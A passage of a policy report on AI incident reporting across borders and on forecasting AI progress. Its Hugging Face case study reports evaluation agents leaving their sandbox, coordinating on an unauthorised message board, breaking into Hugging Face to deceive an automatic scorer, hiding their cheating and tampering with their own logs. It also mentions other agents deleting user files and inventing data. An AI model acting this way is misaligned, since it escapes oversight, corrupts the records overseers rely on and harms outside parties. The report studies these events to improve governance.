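A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are published, so one option is to test it more beforehand. The developer can fine-tune the model for harmful tasks to see what a determined attacker could get from it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. It can also offer the model only through its own servers for a few months and watch what happens. Neither step shows what people will do with tools that don't exist yet, so the decision to publish needs a wider margin of safety than it would for a model the developer could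 withdraw.

Some monitoring remains possible after release. Many people run open models through hosting companies, which can look for misuse and remove a dangerous version from their servers. Developers can also build hidden patterns into a model's output so that investigators can trace it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls for more research on how to reconcile this tracing with privacy. Determined users can often remove the patterns from text, so these measures are more likely to catch careless users than skilled criminals.

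Open weights also make some kinds of evaluation easier. Institutes can keep testing the same version for years, and a hospital that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to accept an unannounced update. If institutes find a new danger, governments can still protect the likely targets, for example by testing which software flaws the model can find and warning the companies that need to fix them.

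## Reporting incidents across borders

Incident reports let an organisation share what it learns from monitoring with others that could not have observed it themselves, such as a regulator, a rival developer or a hospital abroad. Volunteers and researchers have built several public databases of AI incidents, but Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that these often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents.

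Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They identified seven choices in designing such a system for AI: its purpose, who reports to whom, which types of incident it covers, how far a danger must have developed before it is reported, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

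### The path of a report

A hypothetical incident shows where these choices arise. A Spanish company uses an agent, built on a Californian developer's frontier model, to collect shipping prices. To finish a task, the agent enters a Kenyan port's computers without permission and copies staff passwords. The port keeps working and nobody is harmed.

The first step is detection. As with the hospital software, no single party sees the whole event, so a reporting system should be open to all of them. The port may notice strange logins but will probably suspect a human criminal. In a European poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. AI users will probably complain to the company they deal with, so that company needs a way to pass complaints on. An employee who notices the problem may fear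 reprisals, which is a reason to allow anonymous reports. However, investigators can't easily ask an anonymous reporter for more details.

Next, somebody has to classify the event. Wei and Heim distinguish between incidents that affect safety, security and rights. The port event is a safety failure for the developer, because its model harmed or could have harmed outsiders, and a security breach for the port. Two authorities could each assume the other is dealing with it.

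Classification also depends on how far the danger developed. A weakness in the agent's safeguards is a hazard, and giving that agent internet access creates a hazardous situation. If the agent tries to enter the port's computers and fails, that is a near miss. Near misses are valuable because they are common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But if staff ask for reports of every hazard, they may receive more than they can read.

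The next step is notification, which can be voluntary or compulsory. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe incidents, in which the company sends a short notice soon after discovery and adds its findings later. The early notice matters for the port, which needs to change its passwords long before anyone can explain the agent's behaviour.

The fourth step, sharing the report abroad, is the least developed for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. National authorities can then filter out events that are only of local interest. In the Paris Declaration, the signatories saw value in sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", but set up no channel for sending a report from, say, California to Kenya.

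Investigators then have to establish why the event happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but cannot regulate airlines, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. Finally, somebody publishes a lesson that other developers can use, ideally after the port has fixed its systems and without instructions that would help an attacker.

The purpose of an incident reporting system affects all the other design choices. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely support both learning from incidents and holding companies accountable, because a company will disclose less to an agency that may fine it. They suggest that governments with both aims may need two systems.

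### Reporting duties in the EU, California and the OECD's framework

Two sets of reporting duties now apply to many of the leading developers. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. California's frontier AI law requires reports of "critical safety incidents". In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a voluntary common reporting framework. Its 29 criteria include the type of harm and the people affected.

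| | EU, most capable models | California, frontier models | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm from a catastrophic risk; stolen weights or loss of control that leads to harm such as injury or death; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Incidents, which involve harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to it |
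| Who reports | The developer | The developer; the public may also report | Any organisation that adopts the form |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No fixed recipient |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |

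EU law also requires separate incident reporting for high-risk systems such as hiring software, but this requirement can have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

The OECD uses "incident" more narrowly than most safety researchers, who include near misses. Its online monitor, which is separate from the reporting framework, uses AI to classify news stories. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) labels that event an incident because users lost data. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) describes a hazard because no harm had yet occurred.

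The port event would produce different answers under the three frameworks, and a worse version of it would change them.

| | The agent copies passwords | The agent also stops the cranes, and a worker dies |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Perhaps reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach, within 5 days | Reportable, within 10 days because of the death |
| California | Probably not reportable | Reportable if it counts as loss of control, within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are still in danger |
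| OECD | An incident or a hazard, depending on whether copying passwords counts as harm | A serious incident |

Neither law guarantees that Kenya will be told about the event. California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but has no provision for passing them to foreign governments. The AI Office could warn Kenya, but the AI Act does not require it to.

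### Incidents the definitions miss

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise both laws for usually requiring reports only after harm has occurred. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer knows about the theft but may never learn how they used the model. The researchers propose immediate international escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm, when a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when someone steals its weights, or when its developer loses control of it.

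Reporting rules can also miss harm that accumulates. The chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A regulator that assessed each image separately might never find a serious incident. EU financial rules address a similar problem by requiring banks to assess computer failures together when they have the same root cause.

Some harm has no clear beginning. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those signs, and half a million incident reports a week would be useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies instead monitor the rate and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses.

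The team tested its eight criteria on ten cases, some real and some constructed. Applying them led to international escalation in five cases, a lower-level alert in two and no international response in three. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which caused no harm, so even criteria designed to catch near misses can exclude one that many governments would want to know about.

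### The Hugging Face incident: who knew what

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of several models, mainly an internal research model it did not intend to release. The models left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

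| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI investigated an outage that agents had caused, then resumed testing | Security leaders, who didn't know about the agents' message board |
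| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | The public, but not that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility | Everyone |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). So Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, knew about it. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

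OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of making the connection, but nearly eight weeks had passed between the first internal observation and the alert of 19 July. A legal deadline is of little use in that period if nobody recognises that it has begun to run.

It is also unclear whether the EU deadline applied. The Next Web notes that the AI Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the work. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and by 12 July the OECD's monitor had listed a case of it deleting users' files, which suggests that it was already on the market. Hennis (2026), writing for a training company in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says that OpenAI did file a report. If so, the company was willing to report, but that doesn't settle whether the law required it to.

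In California, OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether the agents deceived it to get around its controls. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents tried to conceal their cheating in an evaluation meant to measure hacking. If this qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 19 July, the report was due by 3 August. If OpenAI discovered it in late May, the report was due in mid-June, before the break-in.

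### What the independent investigation added

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

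They found that about 1,200 agents had sent some 70,000 messages on the unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. News reports had described the agents as trying to steal the answers to a test, but the agents could already produce those answers. This matters to other developers because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main motive.

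The investigators also found that the agents had a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A developer's records may therefore be unreliable when a regulator needs them to investigate an incident, so somebody should keep copies that the agents can't alter.

OpenAI had asked the investigators to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't independently explain why staff failed to act on the warnings in May and June. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, which is reassuring about the week they studied.

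Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Hugging Face had published its own account on 29 July, with more technical evidence than OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law forcing companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. The Decoder reported that METR has proposed a less public approach, in which companies would log incidents systematically and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

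### The gaps OpenAI admitted

OpenAI acknowledged that it had responded badly to early warnings and that some of them should have led to earlier action. It promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already had sections on detecting incidents, responding to them and reporting them externally, but the information inside the company didn't reach the people who could have used it.

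OpenAI also admitted a gap in public disclosure after outside researchers revealed a second case, in which its agents had written roughly 18,000 strange posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* quotes the company's response that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that the EU code has the same gap. The posts show agents acting outside their limits, but they are not clearly a cybersecurity breach or a serious harm.

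*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a voluntary disclosure procedure that OpenAI introduced on 16 September. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, have no deadline. A case like the one involving Hugging Face would probably be treated as complex. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders, but not to anyone outside the company.

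OpenAI released six reports that day, including one about a model that searched for other people's exposed access keys and then invented earnings data. Disclosure had been slow. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, eleven months before publication, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the October incident only months after it happened.

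### The nuclear event scale

Common severity levels would help a government decide quickly which foreign reports need attention. The best-known example is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Of its seven levels, 1 to 3 are incidents and 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

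An event's level can depend on harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, or the loss of safety systems. A fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain in 1989 released no radiation but was rated level 3 because it disabled so many safety systems. An AI scale could use similar criteria, which would place the Hugging Face incident well above most events with equally modest damage, because several layers of protection failed and hundreds of agents acted together.

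The scale also has weaknesses. The country where an event happens proposes the rating, often before it knows much. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 after a month. A foreign government that relied on the first rating would have underestimated the accident about a thousandfold. The scale also ends at 7, so Fukushima has the same rating as Chernobyl, although the Japanese regulator estimated at the time that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material into the air.

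Radiation also gives nuclear engineers a common unit, while AI incidents can involve fraud, deaths, stolen data or psychological distress. Gomez and colleagues found that two of their cases reached level 3 of a five-level scale in several categories but level 4 in none. Adding the categories together might not help if each level were ten times as severe as the last. Three equal harms at level 3 would come to

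3 + log₁₀ 3 ≈ 3.5

and it would take ten to reach level 4. An AI scale could instead give separate levels for injuries, economic damage and failed safeguards. That would be less convenient for headlines, but a government could see why an event received its rating.

### Twenty-four hours to report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on the international spread of disease, impose the kind of cross-border reporting duty that AI lacks. The current version has applied to nearly every country since 2007. Each country keeps a national contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any time. A country should assess an urgent event within 48 hours and, if it may be an international emergency, must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.

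Officials decide by asking four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two positive answers are enough to require notification. For four diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, a single case requires it. Similarly, Gomez and colleagues want three kinds of AI event to be escalated immediately.

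The system can work quickly. American laboratories confirmed a second case of a new swine influenza on 17 April 2009, and the United States notified WHO the next day. But WHO learned of the first known cluster of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by the Wuhan health authority, not from a formal notification by China. It asked China for information on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January. In doing so, WHO relied on the regulations, which allow it to act on unofficial reports and ask governments to confirm them.

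After Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, an AI body with this power could have asked every major developer whether its agents were involved. OpenAI might then have searched its records before its own alert on 19 July, although nobody can know whether it would have found the answer sooner.

The International Health Regulations do little to protect a country that reports promptly, and they set no penalty for reporting late. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. A government that reports promptly may therefore suffer more than one that waits, which would be a poor incentive to copy in a system for reporting AI incidents.

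### How computer emergency teams share warnings

Computer emergency response teams rely mainly on trust. In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US government funded the first response team that month, and other organisations soon set up their own. When another worm spread in 1989, the teams struggled to coordinate across languages, time zones and technical conventions. In 1990 they formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now links more than 700 teams in over 100 countries.

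FIRST gives its members contacts and common rules but doesn't command them. If a Norwegian team traces an attack to a server in Brazil, it can find the right Brazilian team and ask it to investigate. The sender can mark information with a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts it to the individual recipients, while green lets them share it within their wider community. New teams need sponsors among existing members, which gives other members some reason to trust a team they don't know.

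The FIRST network could be the fastest existing route for reporting an event such as the break-in at the Kenyan port, since an attack by an AI agent looks much like any other attack to the victim. AI developers would need to run contact points that can identify their own agents' activity from an internet address or access key, but FIRST cannot make a developer answer. It is also better suited to urgent technical warnings than to public explanations, because members may never be allowed to publish what they received.

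Politics also affects the network. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian teams. An AI network that admitted only friendly countries would lose contact with some of the developers whose incidents matter most.

### Penalties, publicity and mandatory reports

Many people who run voluntary reporting systems argue that punishment discourages people from reporting. Their best evidence is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since it began in the 1970s. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator can't use them for enforcement, with some exceptions. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

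However, companies may not take part even when reporting is protected. American railways have a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers may resemble the railways more than the airlines, because they compete fiercely and a detailed report could help a rival. OpenAI's handling of the wiki case is further evidence against relying on goodwill alone.

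Mandatory reporting has worked in other fields. Manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit an estimated 90% of the reports in the main American database of medical product problems. Laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But companies take advantage of vague rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

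The size of the penalty also matters, as it does for promises of restraint. A company that considers only money will report if the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty for concealment exceeds the cost of reporting, including legal risk and bad publicity. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the expected penalty is at most $300,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so the expected penalty at the same chance of discovery is up to €180 million. Keeping reports confidential would also help by lowering the cost of reporting.

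Publicity about one developer's incident can either discourage or encourage others to disclose their own. After the Hugging Face incident, 15 American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and California sued the company in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Another developer might conclude that it should say as little as possible. Yet Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's admission may have made it easier for the two companies to disclose, though they may also have expected someone else to reveal the events.

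The evidence favours different reporting rules for different kinds of incident. Developers should have to report serious harm and a short list of dangerous near misses, with a heavy penalty for hiding them. A separate body that cannot fine anyone could collect reports of other near misses in confidence. Reporting promptly should not excuse the negligence that caused an incident, but a regulator can reasonably punish developers who conceal incidents much more severely than those who report them honestly.

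This division is harder to maintain across borders. California could promise not to use a confidential report against a developer, but that promise would not bind a Kenyan court or a European regulator that received a copy. An agreement to share reports would therefore need to limit how receiving governments use them. Otherwise, developers would tell their own regulator as little as the law allows.

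## Foresight: forming a shared view of what is coming

Incident reports describe past events, but governments have to start some preparations years before they need them. An AI standard takes about three years to write, and a new testing institute needs money and staff before it can test anything. Foresight is organised work on possible futures, including forecasts, scenarios and scanning for early signs, to inform current decisions. To make decisions together, countries also need roughly similar expectations. A government that expects AI to take over AI research next year will want different rules from one that expects this in 2050.

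### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models are an extreme case, since their developers can't recall them once misuse has begun.

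Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct cheaply, such as keeping alternatives available.

The American scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz helped to develop anticipatory governance in the 2000s. It aims to prepare for a range of outcomes without having to predict the right one, and it combines three activities. Foresight explores several possible futures, engagement involves the public before people have settled opinions, and integration has social scientists work alongside engineers while the social scientists' findings can still change the design. In July 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called for more "adaptive and anticipatory" governance of AI, according to the transcript of the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*. He suggested continually updated lists of risks, controlled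 test environments and release in stages.

Staged release is the kind of measure Collingridge would have favoured, because it is useful even if every forecast is wrong. Other preparations, such as training inspectors, depend much more on someone seeing the need in time.

### Five ways of looking ahead

Scanning means searching research papers, patents, job advertisements, spending and incident databases for early signs of change, to produce a list of developments to watch. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, suggests tracking scores on private tests and how much AI helps AI researchers. It also treats spending as a signal. Large technology companies invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, presumably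 because they expect large returns, though some may mainly fear falling behind. Scanning fails when the important signs are hidden, and the companies hold the best data on how far AI has automated AI research, such as records of code changes.

Trend extrapolation takes a series of past measurements and extends it. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a human professional would need. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. If the doubling time stays constant, the time needed to get from one horizon to a longer one is

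time needed = doubling time × log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

On 20 April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. At one doubling every seven months, models would reach eight hours, a full working day, after 7 × log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 17 months, in September 2027. At one doubling every four months, they would reach it in February 2027. On 8 May METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With that starting point, even the seven-month doubling time gives February 2027. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which measurements the forecaster includes.

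A trend can also stop holding, or measure the wrong thing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon AI systems would need before an AI company could replace its programmers with them, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Expert surveys show how widely specialists' opinions differ. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. But when the question was about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time businesses need to adopt AI. However, the survey asked when automation would be feasible, not when businesses would adopt it, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes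 from the wording. A government that relied on only one of the two questions could plan for a date that is decades too early or too late.

In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities on precisely defined questions, and organisers score them once the answers are known. Organisers can then see who has been accurate, and they usually get better results by combining many people's forecasts. The method works best for questions that will be answered within a year or two. It provides little evidence about whether anyone can forecast an unprecedented event decades away, and a question precise enough to score may leave out what a government wants to know.

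AI systems now forecast nearly as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round of a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. That gap could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, it was 20 points. A government without a forecasting unit could soon use these systems to update hundreds of forecasts every day at little cost. But the systems learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

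Scenarios are stories about how the future might unfold. Scenario writers usually pick the factors that matter most and are least certain, such as the speed of progress and the number of leading companies, and write a consistent story for each combination. Officials can then test a plan against every story without having to agree on which is most likely. But a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. The conclusions people draw from scenarios also depend on their assumptions. In RAND exercises in 2024, policy recommendations varied dramatically with how participants defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and with how much time they thought they had.

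### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For a single event it is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event happened. A forecaster who had given it a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who had given it 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

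One event can't show which of them is the better forecaster, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Over many events with a true chance of 10%, the first forecaster would average 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and the second 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.34. Forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a useful minimum standard.

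Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares what happened in 2025 with forecasts from a survey of 421 people taken around the start of that year. The typical participant gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium that year, 65% for a similar rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts, where lower is better, was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Governments that had relied on them would have been least prepared for the rise in the risk from weapons.

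### How past AI forecasts fared

The largest early test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events. The institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

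Both the superforecasters and the specialists underestimated AI. The superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models reached on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the month it won one. Across these four outcomes, the superforecasters' probabilities averaged 9.7% and the specialists' averaged 24.6%. If the superforecasters' probabilities were well calibrated and the outcomes were independent, all four would occur in about one in 32,000 tournaments. But the outcomes all depended on the general pace of AI progress, so together they are closer to a single large surprise than to four separate ones.

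The participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Combining the forecasts made them much more accurate, but even the combined forecast did not clearly beat the trend rule.

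Forecasters made the same error about AI in other contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters greatly underestimated progress on two difficult tests. Despite knowing about that mistake, they underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest. Later forecasts had more varied results. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's comparison, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a regular panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

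| Question | When asked | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, by end of 2025 | Around start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, by end of 2025 | Around start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench, hacking puzzles, by end of 2025 | Around start of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at end of 2025 | Around start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
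| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | Around start of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Year AI first solves a major open mathematics problem | December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

The last forecast, from more than 1,000 published AI researchers, was off by nearly three decades despite their specialist knowledge. Todd, a writer on AI who had argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, gave a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He attributes his errors partly to not knowing whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, which led him to often choose a number halfway between the old rate and the new one.

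Leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate progress somewhat, and by Todd's estimate what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the research group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was also too fast on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Given the overall record, governments have good reason to prepare for capabilities to arrive earlier than surveys of experts suggest. They have less reason to expect the social effects early, since public concern grew more slowly than forecasters expected and Todd found no large effect on employment by October 2026.

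### The forecast of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

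Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR used an index that combines Anthropic's results on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's contribution is

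1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

AI speeds up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Both inputs to this estimate are uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the 1.9 figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI's share of the extra speed were 50%, the result would be about 1.45. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its study omits the evidence for this, so outsiders can't check it.

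Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Extending the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic gives late 2027.
- Their full model, limited to cases that match METR's estimate for November, gives February 2027.

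The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence, so an error in the data from Anthropic would affect several of them at once. The team published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. In August, even its most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one METR found below 4%, so either the model was missing something important or something very unlikely happened.

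If forecasters use all the evidence they have, their next revision should be about as likely to move their dates earlier as later. The AI Futures Project had already brought its dates forward by more than a year in April (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and slightly in August. Three moves in the same direction in a year suggest that the project had been too slow to accept the faster trend, although METR's data was also new.

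The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expected something very different in April and May. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, the expert expected it around 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which implies roughly a 20% chance overall by 2039. Different definitions can't explain the gap, because the panel's AGI only had to match strong professionals at most non-physical tasks, which is easier than outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The experts answered six months before METR's study appeared, so some may have changed their minds since, but governments don't have a shared forecast to work from.

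Sarma and colleagues recommend treating such forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Governments can accept that rapid acceleration is plausible without agreeing on when it would happen. They would still have to decide in advance what evidence should make them act.

### Three sources of a shared assessment

The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began with the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

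The International AI Safety Report appeared in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in autumn 2025. Such a report can quickly become outdated. The first edition covered evidence up to 5 December 2024, and 15 days later OpenAI announced much better results from its model o3, so the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note before publication. The 2026 edition covers how AI might develop up to 2030, from a slowdown to rapid acceleration, but doesn't give its own probabilities for these outcomes.

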